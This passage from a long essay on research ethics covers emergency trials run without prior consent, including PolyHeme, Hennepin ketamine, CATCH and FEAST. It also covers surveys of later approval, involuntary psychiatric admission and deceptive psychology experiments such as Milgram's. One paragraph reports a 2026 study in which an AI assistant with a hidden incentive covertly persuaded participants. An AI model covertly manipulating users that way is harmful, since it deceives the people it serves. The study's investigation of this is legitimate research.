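If no surrogate is available, the investigators must, where feasible, try to reach another family member and ask whether he objects. A cousin with no legal authority can therefore keep the patient out of the trial, though he can't consent for her. This seems right, because he may know that she has always hated the idea of medical experiments, and the trial can proceed without her.

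### Consulting the community

Community consultation is meant to give some voice to people who will be unable to speak for themselves. It requires discussions, before the study starts, with representatives of the communities where the study will take place and from which the patients will come. These communities may differ, for example if a hospital near a motorway treats drivers from all over the state. Researchers typically hold public meetings, survey people by telephone or visit local groups.

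Public disclosure is a separate, one-way requirement. Before the study begins, researchers must announce the plan, its risks and its expected benefits, so that people who object can at least complain or get an opt-out bracelet. Afterward, researchers must publish the results and the demographic make-up of the patients, which makes it harder to conceal a bad result or the fact that the risks fell mostly on one group.

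In its comment on the proposal, the Indian Health Service, which provides health care to Native Americans, pointed out that researchers may fail to get a surrogate's consent either because she has no telephone or because she distrusts researchers and would say no. Waiving consent gives the patient a chance to take part in the first case, but in the second it enrols the patient against the family's wishes, and this will happen most often in the communities that distrust research most. The FDA agreed and said that it would not consider waiving consent where people would refuse if asked.

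The rule can't guarantee this for individuals. Suppose a survey finds that 80% of a city's residents would agree to be in the clotting trial. If the patients are like the other residents, about one in five of them would have said no, and nobody can tell which ones. The rule also requires consultation rather than a vote and sets no minimum level of support, so a board may approve a study that many residents oppose. The board may also keep the study out. The FDA said this would not be unfair to the community, because justice requires only that the community have the opportunity to take part.

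Finally, an independent data monitoring committee must oversee the trial. It can review the results as they accumulate and recommend stopping if patients on the new treatment are doing badly. Stopping may protect later patients, though it can't help those already harmed.

### Notice and a right to leave

As soon as feasible, the researchers must tell the patient that she is in the study, explain it, and tell her that she can stop at any time without losing any benefits she is entitled to. If she is still incapacitated, they must tell her surrogate or, if they can't reach one, a relative, and then tell her too once she improves. If she dies before they reach anyone, they must still inform her family if they can.

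Her enrolment does not depend on her later consent. The paramedics acted lawfully if the study met the conditions, even if she is outraged when she finds out, and her approval would not make up for a failure to meet them. The rule relies on review and public notice beforehand, and then gives her a right to leave the study.

In the clotting trial, that right may not protect the patient much. She received her only dose in the ambulance, so all she can refuse is further blood tests and follow-up visits. She cannot withdraw her existing data either, because the FDA requires all the results when it judges whether a product is safe. The FDA has good reason to require them, because the drug would look safer than it was if the patients who did badly were the most likely to withdraw their data. But these limits mean that almost all of her protection has to come before the accident.

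The protection also has gaps. Researchers must say whether compensation is available for injuries, but the rule does not require them to provide any. One critic asked who would pay to look after a patient whom a trial had "saved" but left in a vegetative state. The FDA replied that existing treatments carry this risk too, but did not say who would pay. The rule, 21 CFR 50.24, also covers only research on products that the FDA regulates, such as drugs and medical devices. A companion waiver with similar conditions covers research that the federal health department funds or conducts, and hospitals can agree to apply the department's rules to all their research. The FDA acknowledged that some studies might still fall under neither the rule nor the waiver.

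### Rules that require asking afterward

The European Union's rule on drug trials resembles the American one in several respects. Under Article 35 of Regulation 536/2014, *Clinical trials in emergency situations*, the emergency must be sudden and serious, with scientific grounds to expect a direct benefit for the patient and no time to obtain consent from her legal representative. The investigator must also certify that he knows of no earlier objection from the patient. The American rule requires no such certificate, although a researcher who saw a refusal bracelet would have to respect it.

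European and American rules probably differ most in how much risk the patient may face. In Europe the trial must pose only minimal risk and burden compared with the standard treatment. In the United States the risk need only be reasonable, and for someone who will probably die anyway, a reasonable risk can be quite large. A European team could fairly easily compare two established drugs without prior consent, but would struggle to get approval to test a new and dangerous one, even if it might save many lives.

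After the first intervention, the European investigator must seek consent to continue "without undue delay" from the patient or her representative, whichever is sooner. If the representative agrees, the investigator must still get the patient's own consent as soon as she can give it. The American notice provision, taken by itself, leaves a patient in the study until she asks to leave, although researchers must use the approved consent form where feasible. A patient who wakes up, is told about the study and says nothing might therefore stay in an American trial, whereas European investigators would need her consent to keep her in.

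The European rules may soon become more flexible. According to a working document from the Council of the European Union, changes that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would permit "regulatory sandboxes", which are closely supervised trials of new methods. Some of these trials could depart from the ordinary procedures for informed consent. The proposal adds no new wording to Article 35.

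The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki*, a statement of ethical principles for medical research, also requires researchers to ask afterward. The 2024 version lets them study people who cannot consent only if the study needs participants with the condition that prevents consent. If no representative is available and the research can't wait, it may proceed if the protocol explains why it includes people who cannot consent and an ethics board has approved it. As soon as possible, the researchers must obtain consent for the patient to remain in the study, either from a representative or from the patient if she recovers. The declaration generally encourages researchers to engage with communities, but does not make consultation a special condition for emergency research.

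Canada's national policy, in TCPS 2's *The Consent Process* (2022), falls between the American and European rules on risk. The risk must be no greater than that of effective standard care, or clearly justified by the prospect of direct benefit to the patient. Researchers must make diligent, documented efforts to reach someone who can decide for her, and they may not enrol her if they know of a relevant directive she made earlier. Once she or a representative can decide, the researchers must promptly seek consent to continue and for any later tests.

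*The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) came into force on 28 April 2026. They apply in all four nations of the United Kingdom, according to the Health Research Authority's *guidance on changes to the clinical trials regulations*. The amendments kept the emergency exception with only small changes of wording. The exception dates from the *Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) Amendment (No.2) Regulations 2006* (2006), which covered incapacitated adults, and regulations in 2008 extended it to children.

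The exception, set out in the part of the regulations titled *Application and interpretation*, applies when a patient needs urgent treatment, the trial also requires urgent action, and it is not reasonably practicable to meet the usual conditions, such as getting a legal representative's consent. The team must follow a procedure that an ethics board has approved. It may not enrol anyone who refused to join the trial while still able to decide.

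According to the HRA's *Research in emergency settings*, the team must seek consent from a legal representative as soon as possible, and in most cases from patients themselves if they recover. In research that doesn't test drugs, like the neck trial, the team asks a consultee instead of a legal representative. The amended regulations also require drug trials to follow the principles of the Declaration of Helsinki, and no longer refer to a list of versions that ends with the 1996 one. The current declaration requires the team to obtain consent to remain in the study, and this requirement presumably now has some legal force in Britain.

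Under all of these rules, enrolment is permissible if the investigators meet the conditions when they start, whether or not the patient later consents. If a woman in Lyon wakes up and refuses, the investigators must end her participation, but enrolling her was still lawful if they had met those conditions.

### The PolyHeme trial

Northfield Laboratories, an Illinois company, made a blood substitute called PolyHeme from human haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. PolyHeme could be given to patients of any blood type and kept far longer than donated blood, so ambulances could have carried it easily.

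Between 2003 and 2006, 29 American trauma centres tested PolyHeme, a blood substitute, under 21 CFR 50.24 on 714 injured patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Before reaching hospital, about half of the patients received PolyHeme and the rest received the usual treatment, a salt solution that replaces lost fluid but carries no oxygen. At the hospital, doctors gave donated blood to patients in the salt solution group who needed it. The PolyHeme group continued to receive PolyHeme instead of blood, up to six units in the first 12 hours.

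In 2006 the ethicists Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson published an open letter to ethics boards, objecting mainly to the hospital stage of the trial. The rule requires that the available treatment be unsatisfactory. The salt solution used in the ambulance arguably was, but the hospital had donated blood, which works, so they thought the trial no longer met this condition once the patient arrived. By then there might also have been time to find a relative who could consent.

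That same year, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on an earlier trial in patients having aortic surgery. Of the 81 patients who received PolyHeme, 10 had heart attacks, compared with none of the 71 who did not. Northfield had ended that trial without publishing the results. The company blamed the heart attacks on how much fluid the doctors had given. Even if that was true, residents at a consultation meeting could hardly judge the risks of the new trial if nobody told them about the old one.

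The trial's defenders said that PolyHeme was intended for battlefields and remote areas, where blood might not arrive for hours. In the cities where the trial took place, the typical journey to hospital took 26 minutes, too short to learn much about it. They also pointed out that donated blood has its own dangers and may contribute to organ failure. An earlier study of 171 patients with injuries or urgent surgery provided some encouraging evidence. Among those who had lost nearly all their own red cells, 25% died, compared with about 65% of similar earlier patients who had refused blood for religious reasons.

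The argument about remote areas explains why the company wanted to continue the experiment in hospital, but not why patients there should go without the donated blood the hospital had available. The argument about the dangers of blood is better, because it at least addresses whether the available treatment was unsatisfactory. But those dangers were much less certain than the benefit of giving blood to someone who is bleeding to death.

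Within 30 days, 13.4% of the PolyHeme group died, compared with 9.6% of the group given standard care. The difference could have been due to chance, and the monitoring committee had reviewed the trial four times and let it continue. But in the full group of patients, the trial did not rule out that PolyHeme was substantially worse than standard care. The FDA declined to approve it in 2009, and Northfield went out of business.

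The boards had to judge the trial by what they could reasonably expect, so the deaths do not prove that they were wrong to approve it. But they could perhaps have expected more harm. In 2008 Charles Natanson and colleagues pooled 16 trials of five blood substitutes and found a 30% higher risk of death and more than twice the risk of a heart attack. They concluded that combining the results as they came in would have revealed the danger to the heart by 2000.

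### Ketamine in Minneapolis

The dispute over ketamine at Hennepin County Medical Center was about researchers who did not use 21 CFR 50.24, the emergency exception. Another federal provision lets ethics boards waive consent for research that poses no more than minimal risk, without community consultation or advance public notice. In 1996 the government deliberately kept this provision for situations that the emergency exception did not cover.

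The hospital runs an ambulance service in Minneapolis. In 2014 and 2015 its researchers compared two sedatives for people who were severely agitated, often because of drugs, alcohol or mental illness. Haloperidol was the paramedics' first choice for one six-month period and ketamine for another. Jon Cole and colleagues published the results for 146 patients in 2016. Ketamine typically worked in 5 minutes and haloperidol in 17. But doctors had to put a breathing tube into 39% of the ketamine patients, compared with 4% of the haloperidol patients. In 2017 the hospital began another study, comparing ketamine with the sedative midazolam.

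In June 2018 the *Star Tribune*, a Minneapolis newspaper, reported on a draft investigation by the city's police oversight office. The office had found that officers sometimes urged paramedics to sedate people with ketamine, and that mentions of the drug in police reports had risen from 3 in 2012 to 62 in 2017. Not all of these people were in the studies, but the article drew attention to the research, and the hospital suspended the second study.

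The campaign group Public Citizen, joined by 64 doctors, ethicists and other academics, then complained to federal regulators. They argued that sedating someone with ketamine plainly carried more than minimal risk, and cited the hospital's own figures on breathing tubes. They also thought the patients needed extra protection, because many were intoxicated or in a mental health crisis.

The hospital replied that its paramedics already used these drugs and decided on medical grounds whom to sedate, and that the researchers had only chosen which drug to give first and recorded what happened. Severe agitation can be fatal, and a patient who is fighting the ambulance crew can't discuss a consent form. On this view, almost all the risk came from the treatment rather than the study.

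That answer is inadequate because the study's calendar determined which drug patients were given first. A man whom paramedics would otherwise have given haloperidol might get ketamine because of the month he fell ill, and he was then much more likely to end up with a breathing tube in his throat. FDA inspectors later criticised the hospital's ethics board over its waivers of consent and its lack of safeguards for vulnerable patients.

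Boards' judgments of minimal risk have become more important since January 2024, when the FDA adopted a similar waiver for the studies it regulates. The Hennepin researchers might not have qualified under 21 CFR 50.24, which would have required them to show that the patients' lives were in danger and that the existing sedatives were unproven or unsatisfactory. They would also have had to present their plans in public, where residents could have asked about the role of the police before paramedics sedated anyone for the study.

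## How often do people approve afterward, and what does their approval show?

The Hennepin researchers did not consult the public before their studies began. In many other emergency trials, researchers have later asked patients and relatives what they thought of how they were recruited. *Views on consent approaches used in emergency and critical care research* (Mahon, Hays and colleagues, 2026) reviews 145 studies from 26 countries on how patients, families, the public and hospital staff regard the alternatives to prior consent. The search ran to July 2024.

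Thirty of these studies dealt with deferred consent, and 13 of the 30 included people who had been in a trial. Of those people and the relatives who answered for them, 61% to 100% found deferred consent acceptable, except in one stroke trial where most objected. Fitzpatrick and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of research on adults and found a similar spread, with acceptance ranging from 50% to 95.6% even in the studies with favourable results. Both reviews attribute some of this variation to how researchers worded their questions, so averaging the figures would be a mistake.

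People can also accept deferred consent without preferring it. Most groups would rather have a relative decide beforehand if one is available. In a survey of the American public about a heart attack trial, 51.1% wanted to give written consent first, and 45.8% preferred to hear about it after enrolment.

### When people find it acceptable

Risk makes the clearest difference. In one study that Fitzpatrick and colleagues reviewed, 92% of respondents were willing to join emergency research with minimal risk, but only 67% if the risk was moderate. Real trials show the same pattern. Acceptance was 95.6% in NICE-SUGAR, which compared two blood sugar targets in intensive care, and 73% in a study that only examined patients' microbes. In ESCAPE, a trial of a procedure that pulls a clot out of an artery in the brain, 78% opposed the way they had been recruited, but the survey was tiny, with 33 of 56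 patients or representatives completing the first questionnaire and 27 the second.

People are also more accepting when a delay would make the treatment less effective, and when the patient might benefit. Some women who had been in a trial during a severe haemorrhage after childbirth thought that asking for their consent at the time would have been pointless. One said she could have been "signing my mortgage away".

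Some of the support comes from a misunderstanding, because many patients assumed that the doctors had picked the best treatment for them. Support fell considerably when researchers made it clear that treatments were assigned at random. So if the cyclist in the neck trial says she is happy with what the crew did, it is worth checking whether she knows that a computer chose it.

### What exactly people approve of

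PAMPer was an American trial in which air ambulance crews gave some badly bleeding patients plasma, the liquid part of blood, on the way to hospital. The researchers enrolled patients under the exception from informed consent and later surveyed 93 patients and relatives. Before they heard anything about the results, 90.3% were glad that they or their relative had been in the trial, 88.2% agreed with that person's enrolment without consent, and 81.7% agreed with using the exception for the trial in general.

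The order of these figures makes sense. A woman who survived a car crash can be glad she was in the trial, and so endorse it, simply because she is alive and thinks the plasma may have helped. The second question is about the missing permission, and she may feel that someone should have phoned her husband. The third is about other people. She knows she doesn't mind, but she can't be sure about the next patient, who might hate the idea or do badly.

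The percentages correspond to 84, 82 and 76 people out of only 93 respondents. The two-person gap between the first two could easily be chance. The drop of six people for the general question is more credible, because Mahon and colleagues cite several other studies in which people accepted their own enrolment more readily than the general practice.

The wording of a survey question can also hide disagreement between groups. In ESETT, a trial of drugs for prolonged seizures, Black and white participants gave similar answers about enrolment in general. But when they were asked specifically about being enrolled without prior permission, 36% of Black participants disagreed with what the researchers had done, compared with 23% of white participants.

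### The families who did not answer

Surveys and consent forms record only the people who reply. A British trial called CATCH shows how much this matters, because its researchers counted the families whose answers they never got. The trial compared three types of central venous catheter, a tube that doctors insert into a large vein to give drugs and take blood. One was standard, one was coated with antibiotics, and one was coated with heparin, which prevents clots. Hospitals already used all three.

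Staff asked the parents first when a child arrived for planned surgery. In an emergency, doctors inserted a randomly chosen catheter, waited until the child was stable, and then asked the parents for permission to use the data and blood samples already collected and to follow the child up.

*Deferred Consent for Randomized Controlled Trials in Emergency Care Settings* (Harron, Woolfall and colleagues, 2015) reports that staff obtained consent from 84% of the emergency families they approached afterward (984 of 1,178) and 69% of the families they approached before planned surgery (441 of 641). The two groups were making different decisions, so the higher rate doesn't show that parents like being asked afterward. Parents who refused before surgery kept their child out of the experiment, while those who refused afterward could keep out only the data, since the catheter was already in. Parents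 asked afterward therefore had much less to gain by refusing, and several later said the decision had been easy.

The 84% also leaves out everyone whom staff never approached. The researchers obtained consent for 72% of the 1,358 emergency children. Of the other 374, the parents of 177 refused, 17 families did not respond, and staff did not approach 180 (Harron, Mok and colleagues, 2016, *CATheter Infections in CHildren (CATCH)*). The true rate of agreement was therefore between 72%, if all the families who gave no answer would have refused, and 87%, if they would all have agreed.

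Missing answers can distort the medical results too. For 60 of the 374 children, there was never an opportunity to approach the family, mainly because the child had left the unit. Of the remaining 314 without consent, 58 died (18%). Of the 984 with consent, 93 died (9.5%). The researchers could analyse only the children with consent, so the death rate in their data was 9.5%, compared with 11.6% for both groups together.

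Not all of the 314 were refusals. *A comprehensive systematic review of stakeholder attitudes* (Furyk et al., 2018) reports that 26 of the children whose parents refused had died. Subtracting these 26 from the totals gives the following breakdown.

| Emergency children in CATCH | Children | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents consented | 984 | 93 | 9.5% |
| Parents refused | 177 | 26 | 14.7% |
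| Staff did not ask, or parents did not reply | 137 | 32 | 23.4% |
| Total | 1,298 | 151 | 11.6% |

More than half of the missing deaths were therefore in families who never answered. Bereaved parents who did answer refused somewhat more often than other parents, 22% against 14%, but most still agreed.

A trial's conclusions can still be right when its data understate the death rate. CATCH was missing data on similar numbers of children from each of its three groups, and no death was related to the type of catheter. But if a new drug killed some children and their parents were the least likely to consent, the missing data could hide the harm. The FDA avoids this danger by requiring all the results. Harron and colleagues propose that ethics boards let researchers use routine hospital records without consent when they have made a reasonable effort to ask, or when asking would do harm. This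 would protect future patients, but researchers would use some data that a family might have wanted to withhold.

### Asking the parents what they thought

For *How parents and practitioners experience research without prior consent (deferred consent)* (2015), Woolfall, Frith and colleagues sent questionnaires to parents who had been invited to join CATCH and interviewed some of them. Of the parents of emergency patients who answered, 93% said they were satisfied with the consent process and none said they were dissatisfied.

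In interviews, about half of the parents said they had been surprised to learn that researchers could postpone consent, and a few had been shocked or angry. One mother said she "wasn't very happy about it, initially". They accepted it once a nurse explained why nobody had asked them first and that hospitals already used all three catheters. The explanation is to the researchers' credit, but it also means that the parents approved after talking with someone who wanted them to consent. Staff in other trials have described pressure to obtain consent before the patient went home.

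Some parents approved of the trial without quite understanding it. One father thought the catheter was for urine, because his child's doctors called the kind used in the trial a "line". Others did not realise that the trial could involve taking extra blood. Nurses at three of the four hospitals in the focus groups had refused to take blood samples for the trial before parents consented, although none of the parents interviewed was upset about the samples.

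A refusal can be as hard to interpret. One family turned CATCH down because a nurse began explaining the trial as staff were lifting their child from the ambulance bed. They thought they would have agreed if she had come at a better time. Mahon and colleagues describe a study of relatives whom researchers had asked to decide for a critically ill patient. Of those who declined, 29% would have agreed if the request had come later.

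Only 275 of the 774 eligible CATCH families filled in the questionnaire, and they were not typical. Of the 157 emergency parents who replied, eight (5%) had refused consent, compared with 15% of all emergency parents who gave staff an answer. Another eight (5%) had lost their child, although nearly 12% of the children in the table died. So the 93% comes largely from parents whose children survived and who had already consented.

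### Bereaved families and people nobody reached

In some emergency trials as many as 60% of the patients die, often before anyone has asked them or their family for consent. Doctors and nurses dread asking bereaved families for consent. In the CATCH trial, two hospitals decided not to pursue bereaved parents by telephone, and one doctor did not send some families the letter about the trial because she thought it would burden them. The ethics committee had also recommended not contacting families if the child had gone home or moved to another hospital before anyone first approached them.

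The staff were relieved that bereaved parents did not complain about the letters. But parents planning a funeral may have no energy to complain, and some parents never received a letter. One bereaved mother learned during her interview that doctors had entered her son in the trial before asking her. She was shocked, and wondered what they would have done if she had said no.

Staff may also be wrong about what grieving parents want. In a postal survey of 68 British families whose children had been seriously ill, 66% of the bereaved parents thought that researchers should tell parents about a trial after a child's death, while 57% of the other parents thought they should not. Only 19 of the families were bereaved, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that people who imagine losing a child, including doctors who decide that a family would rather not know, are poor judges of what bereaved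 parents prefer.

Other people are missing because researchers never invited them to answer. Most of the studies that Mahon and colleagues reviewed either included only English speakers or did not mention interpreters. Researchers who reported how many people they excluded because of language had excluded between 3% and 14%. Some studies also excluded people with cognitive impairments or difficulty communicating.

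This might matter less if such people held the same views as everyone else, but nobody knows whether they do. Several American studies found no link between race and support for research without consent. Others found lower support in some minority groups; in one, about 23% of Hispanic respondents supported such research, compared with 58% of others. Researchers often combined everyone who was not white into a single category, which makes these results hard to interpret. Ethnic minorities suffer a disproportionate share of serious injuries in the areas where American researchers have run trauma trials, so the people least represented in some surveys may be among the most likely to end up in the trials.

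Mahon and colleagues judged the risk of bias from non-response to be high in about a quarter of the studies and unclear in another quarter. Fewer than half of the quantitative studies reported how many people had not replied, and none corrected for non-response in the analysis.

### Does approval depend on how things turned out?

Approval depends partly on the outcome. Mahon and colleagues cite studies in which patients who had recovered well were more accepting than patients who had not. People also became more positive about their enrolment when researchers told them that a trial had succeeded, and more negative when told that it had failed. The PAMPer researchers asked respondents to imagine different results, and approval was significantly higher if plasma saved lives, as it actually did, than if it made no difference or did harm.

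Outcomes don't fully explain why people approve afterward. One study found that patients' outcomes made no difference to their spouses' opinions. In a trial of treatment for brain injury, 78% of those later surveyed about their own enrolment accepted the use of the exception from informed consent, compared with 72% of people in the community consultation beforehand. If approval came mostly from hindsight, one might expect a bigger difference, though the two surveys covered different people.

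The approval rates in these trials also leave out patients who died. NICE-SUGAR found that the stricter blood sugar target raised the death rate at 90 days from 24.9% to 27.5%. Its 95.6% acceptance rate came from a survey of participants who were alive to answer, so even a rate that high is compatible with a treatment that killed some of the people in the trial.

The FEAST trial is a more troubling example. Children with severe infections and poor circulation often arrive at African hospitals close to death. Doctors in rich countries would typically give them a bolus, a large amount of fluid delivered quickly through a vein, but nobody had properly tested this in hospitals without intensive care. Kathryn Maitland and colleagues did so in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania, and published the results in *Mortality after Fluid Bolus in African Children with Severe Infection* (2011). In the main comparison,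 of 3,141 children, about 10.5% of those who received a bolus died within 48 hours, compared with 7.3% of those who did not. The bolus caused roughly one extra death for every 30 children who received it.

When there was time, staff asked for the parents' full consent before treatment. Otherwise they read out a paragraph about the trial, asked for quick verbal agreement and came back for full consent later. Furyk and colleagues report that about half of the children entered the trial each way, and that only 0.4% of the parents who agreed verbally withdrew afterward.

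This apparent near-unanimous approval does not include parents whose child died after the verbal agreement. The investigators and the ethics committees thought it would be unethical to go back to those parents, so the investigators kept the child's data without further consent. This was humane and avoided the bias in CATCH, but it meant the families the treatment had harmed most never had the chance to withdraw.

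Researchers also interviewed 34 parents of children in the trial, along with other parents and staff, at hospitals in Kenya and Uganda. Parents supported the two-step process and saw the early verbal agreement as a protection for both sides. But many understood little of the research, and almost a quarter described what had happened as ordinary medical care. The interviews were about how staff had asked for consent, so we cannot tell from them whether parents would still have approved if they had known that the fluid made children more likely to die.

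Even parents who learned the result could not have known whether it applied to their own child. About three in ten of the deaths in the bolus groups would not have happened without the bolus, but nobody can tell which deaths those were. A mother whose son recovered after a bolus would naturally think it had saved him, although he had probably recovered in spite of it. Her approval would be sincere but worthless as evidence that the treatment was good. The harm was found only by comparing the children who got a bolus with those who did not.

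### Will detained patients say thank you?

Most patients in these trials were too ill to object, but psychiatric patients often do. Many countries legally allow doctors to detain some of them in hospital and treat them anyway. Their later views are therefore a harder test of the idea that people come to approve.

Alan Stone, an American psychiatrist who taught law at Harvard, made that expectation the basis of a policy in *Mental Health and Law* (1975). American courts and legislatures were moving toward detaining people only if they were dangerous. Stone thought dangerous people were mainly a matter for the criminal law, and that hospitals should take patients they could help. He proposed that the state detain someone only if she has a severe illness that doctors can diagnose reliably, she is likely to suffer great distress without treatment, and an effective treatment is available. Her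 illness must also be what makes her refuse, and a reasonable person in her position would accept the treatment. He called this the "thank you" theory, because he expected a patient who met these conditions to be grateful once she was well.

Doctors can check all of Stone's conditions before they act, so they can apply his theory without waiting for the patient's thanks. The theory predicts that the patient will be thankful later, and researchers have since tested that prediction.

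For *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999), William Gardner, Charles Lidz and colleagues interviewed American psychiatric patients just after admission and again some weeks after they had gone home. Of those who had at first said that they did not need to be in hospital, 52% now thought that they had needed it. Only 5% changed their minds in the other direction. Stone was about half right that patients would come to agree that they had needed treatment, but largely wrong that they would be grateful. Patients who had felt coerced at admission generally still felt that they had been coerced, and they did not seem grateful, even if they now agreed that they had needed treatment.

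For *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months* (2010), Stefan Priebe and colleagues followed more than 2,000 involuntary patients in 11 European countries. After a month, between 39% and 71% of patients, depending on the country, thought their admission had been right. After three months, the range was 46% to 86%. Differences this large suggest that approval depends on more than the illness. Some countries may detain people with better reason, or treat them more kindly in hospital.

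Results in England were less encouraging over a longer period. For *Patients' views and readmissions 1 year after involuntary hospitalisation* (2009), Priebe and another group of colleagues interviewed about half of the eligible patients in the first week, and about half of those again a year later. Of the patients interviewed a year later, 40% thought their admission had been justified. They were only about a quarter of all eligible patients, so the known approvals amount to roughly one in ten of everyone eligible. The patients who could not be found may have been doing well and wanted to forget the experience, or they may have been avoiding anyone connected with the hospital.

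A supporter of Stone could object that some of these patients were still ill. To address this, Gareth Owen and colleagues studied 115 patients who lacked the capacity to decide about treatment when they entered hospital, some of whom were detained, in *Retrospective views of psychiatric in-patients regaining mental capacity* (2009). After a month of treatment, they asked the patients what they thought of the decisions others had made for them. Of those who had regained capacity, 83% approved, a significantly higher share than among those who had not. Detained patients approved about as often as the rest.

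This is the best evidence for the theory, and it fits the view that a recovered patient can speak for herself better than she could at the height of her illness. But assessing capacity may remove some critics from the group whose opinions count. To have capacity, a patient must be able to weigh information about her condition, and psychiatrists may doubt that she can if she still denies being ill. Such a patient is also likely to think that the treatment was wrong. In addition, the patients who regained capacity are mostly those who got better. The treatment may have left the others no better off, or worse, and their lower approval could reflect this as well as their illness.

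The sample was also small, so the margin of error around the 83% ran from 66% to 93%. As many as a third of recovered patients might not have approved.

### What a high approval rate can support

A high approval rate is mainly useful for predicting what other people will think. If nearly everyone who went through an intervention answered the survey, understood what had happened and approved, a doctor has good reason to expect that the next patient will approve too. That is much better evidence than a hunch about what patients want. A high rate can also reassure an ethics board that the practice is unlikely to destroy trust in the hospital. But a survey cannot settle the philosophical question of whether such a prediction justifies acting without permission.

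The prediction holds only for similar interventions. The CATCH parents who supported deferred consent were thinking of catheters that hospitals already used. Many of them had doubts about deferring consent for a new drug, or for anything that would greatly change a child's care. A researcher who cited their 93% satisfaction to support a trial of an untested drug would be claiming approval they had not given.

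A high approval rate also doesn't show that acting first was better than asking first. In CATCH, 97% of parents asked before planned surgery were satisfied with the process, slightly more than the 93% of parents asked afterward in emergencies. Nobody in either group was dissatisfied. Parents seem to have been content either way, perhaps because the nurses were considerate and the children were well cared for. If so, their satisfaction gives researchers little reason to skip prior consent when there is time to ask.

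A survey, like community consultation, cannot identify in advance the people who will object, and some of them object on principle. In a survey of people who had requested a bracelet to keep them out of a cardiac arrest trial, 87% opposed all research under the American exception. Later approval from most other patients would not answer their objection.

Low approval is often easier to interpret than high approval, because who gets to answer tends to raise the rate. Patients who died cannot object, bereaved families are often not asked, and many of those who reply have already agreed to stay in the trial. People with a grievance may be more likely to fill in a questionnaire, which would lower the rate, so the opposition in ESCAPE could be overstated. Even so, when 78% of respondents object, the researchers should find out why before they enrol anyone else in the same way.

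## Does telling people the truth afterward make up for deceiving them?

Emergency researchers act before getting consent because the patient cannot answer. Participants in a deceptive psychology study can answer, but the researchers mislead them because an honest request would spoil the result. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether people help a stranger who collapses. If she tells volunteers what she is studying, nearly all of them will help. So she invites them to a reading test and pays an actor to fall down in the corridor.

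The unconscious cyclist had made no decision for the ambulance crew to override, whereas the volunteer has agreed to take part, but only in a reading test. Some volunteers would have refused if they had known about the actor, and the psychologist could have found out which ones by asking. Emergency patients also usually have some chance of benefiting from the trial, while the volunteer gets a small payment and the knowledge mostly helps other people. Deception is therefore harder to justify than emergency enrolment, although it usually does much less harm. Researchers rely on debriefing to provide the missing justification.

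### What the rules allow

The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits a deceptive study only if its likely value justifies the deception and no honest method would work. Psychologists may not deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception to participants as early as is feasible, preferably when each person finishes taking part, and no later than the end of data collection. Waiting until then can keep early participants from warning later ones about the deception.

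The code also requires psychologists to let participants withdraw their data. The volunteer can't undo her participation, but she can stop the psychologist from using her data. Such withdrawals can bias the results, which is why the FDA does not allow them in drug trials. If the volunteers who stepped over the actor withdraw their data out of embarrassment, people will look kinder than they are. That bias seems acceptable, because a wrong answer about kindness is less dangerous than a wrong answer about a drug.

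Disguising a study's purpose is less serious than hiding the study itself, because people who know they are in a study can still leave if they get uncomfortable, even if they are wrong about what it is testing. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* cites the psychologists Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who think some research on misinformation would be impossible without deception but hold that researchers must tell people at the outset that they are taking part in research.

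United States law lets people agree in advance to be deceived. A federal provision, 45 CFR 46.104(d)(3), exempts some studies of adults from most federal research rules, including full review by an ethics board. Participants must agree beforehand to take part, and what the researchers do to them must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have significant lasting ill effects. The researchers must also have no reason to think that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. Asking people to play an online game would qualify. A study that deceives participants about its nature or purposes is exempt only if they agreed to take part after the researchers warned them that they would be unaware of these or misled about them.

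This is prior consent to being misled, even though the participant doesn't know what the lie will be. Similarly, if you tell your friends that you love surprise parties, you give them permission to lie to you about their plans for Saturday. But the permission covers only roughly what you could have expected, so it doesn't allow them to get you to the restaurant by saying that your mother is in hospital.

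People can disagree about how clear the warning must be. In the experiment reported in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants discussed a fictional everyday scenario with an AI assistant that had a hidden incentive. The consent form said that the researchers would not describe every detail up front and that some content might be mildly persuasive. Afterward, the researchers revealed the incentive, asked participants whether it was morally wrong, and debriefed them fully. A careful reader of that form would expect the researchers to withhold something, but she might not expect the assistant to be working against her.

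Researchers can also deceive participants legally without using the exemption. Under the provision that the Hennepin researchers relied on, an ethics board can review a deceptive study in the ordinary way and waive or alter consent if the risk is minimal. Participants don't have to agree to be deceived, but researchers must give them the relevant information afterward whenever this is appropriate. So American rules can require a debriefing when researchers deceive people, and they allow less scrutiny if participants agreed to the deception in advance.

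### Milgram's volunteers

The best-known attempt to justify deception by the participants' later approval concerns Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. In 1961 and 1962 Milgram, a Yale psychologist, recruited people from around New Haven for what he called a study of memory. The experimenter told each volunteer to give a man in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to raise the voltage each time. The man was working with Milgram and received no shocks. Of the 40 volunteers in the first version Milgram published, in 1963, 26 continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts. Many sweated and trembled, and some had fits of nervous laughter.

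In *Some Thoughts on Ethics of Research* (1964), the psychologist Diana Baumrind objected that Milgram had exploited the trust volunteers bring to a laboratory and their inclination to do as the psychologist asks. She doubted that a friendly talk afterward could repair the damage. A man who discovers that he will hurt a stranger on request may think less of himself and find it harder to trust people in authority. Psychologists later called this kind of unrequested self-knowledge "inflicted insight". Debriefing does not solve the problem, because the man is relieved to hear that nobody was hurt but still knows what he was willing to do.

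Milgram replied the same year with a survey of his participants, 92% of whom answered. About 84% were glad or very glad to have taken part, 15% were neither glad nor sorry, and 1.3% were sorry. Four in five thought researchers should do more experiments of this kind, and 74% said they had learned something of personal importance. Participants who had obeyed to the end were about as glad as those who had stopped.

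Milgram came to rely heavily on these answers. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), he wrote that the central moral justification for his procedure was that it was "judged acceptable by those who have taken part in it". This is close to the theory of subsequent consent that Chwang defended 35 years later, but most of Milgram's evidence concerned whether participants were glad they had taken part, which Chwang distinguishes from consent.

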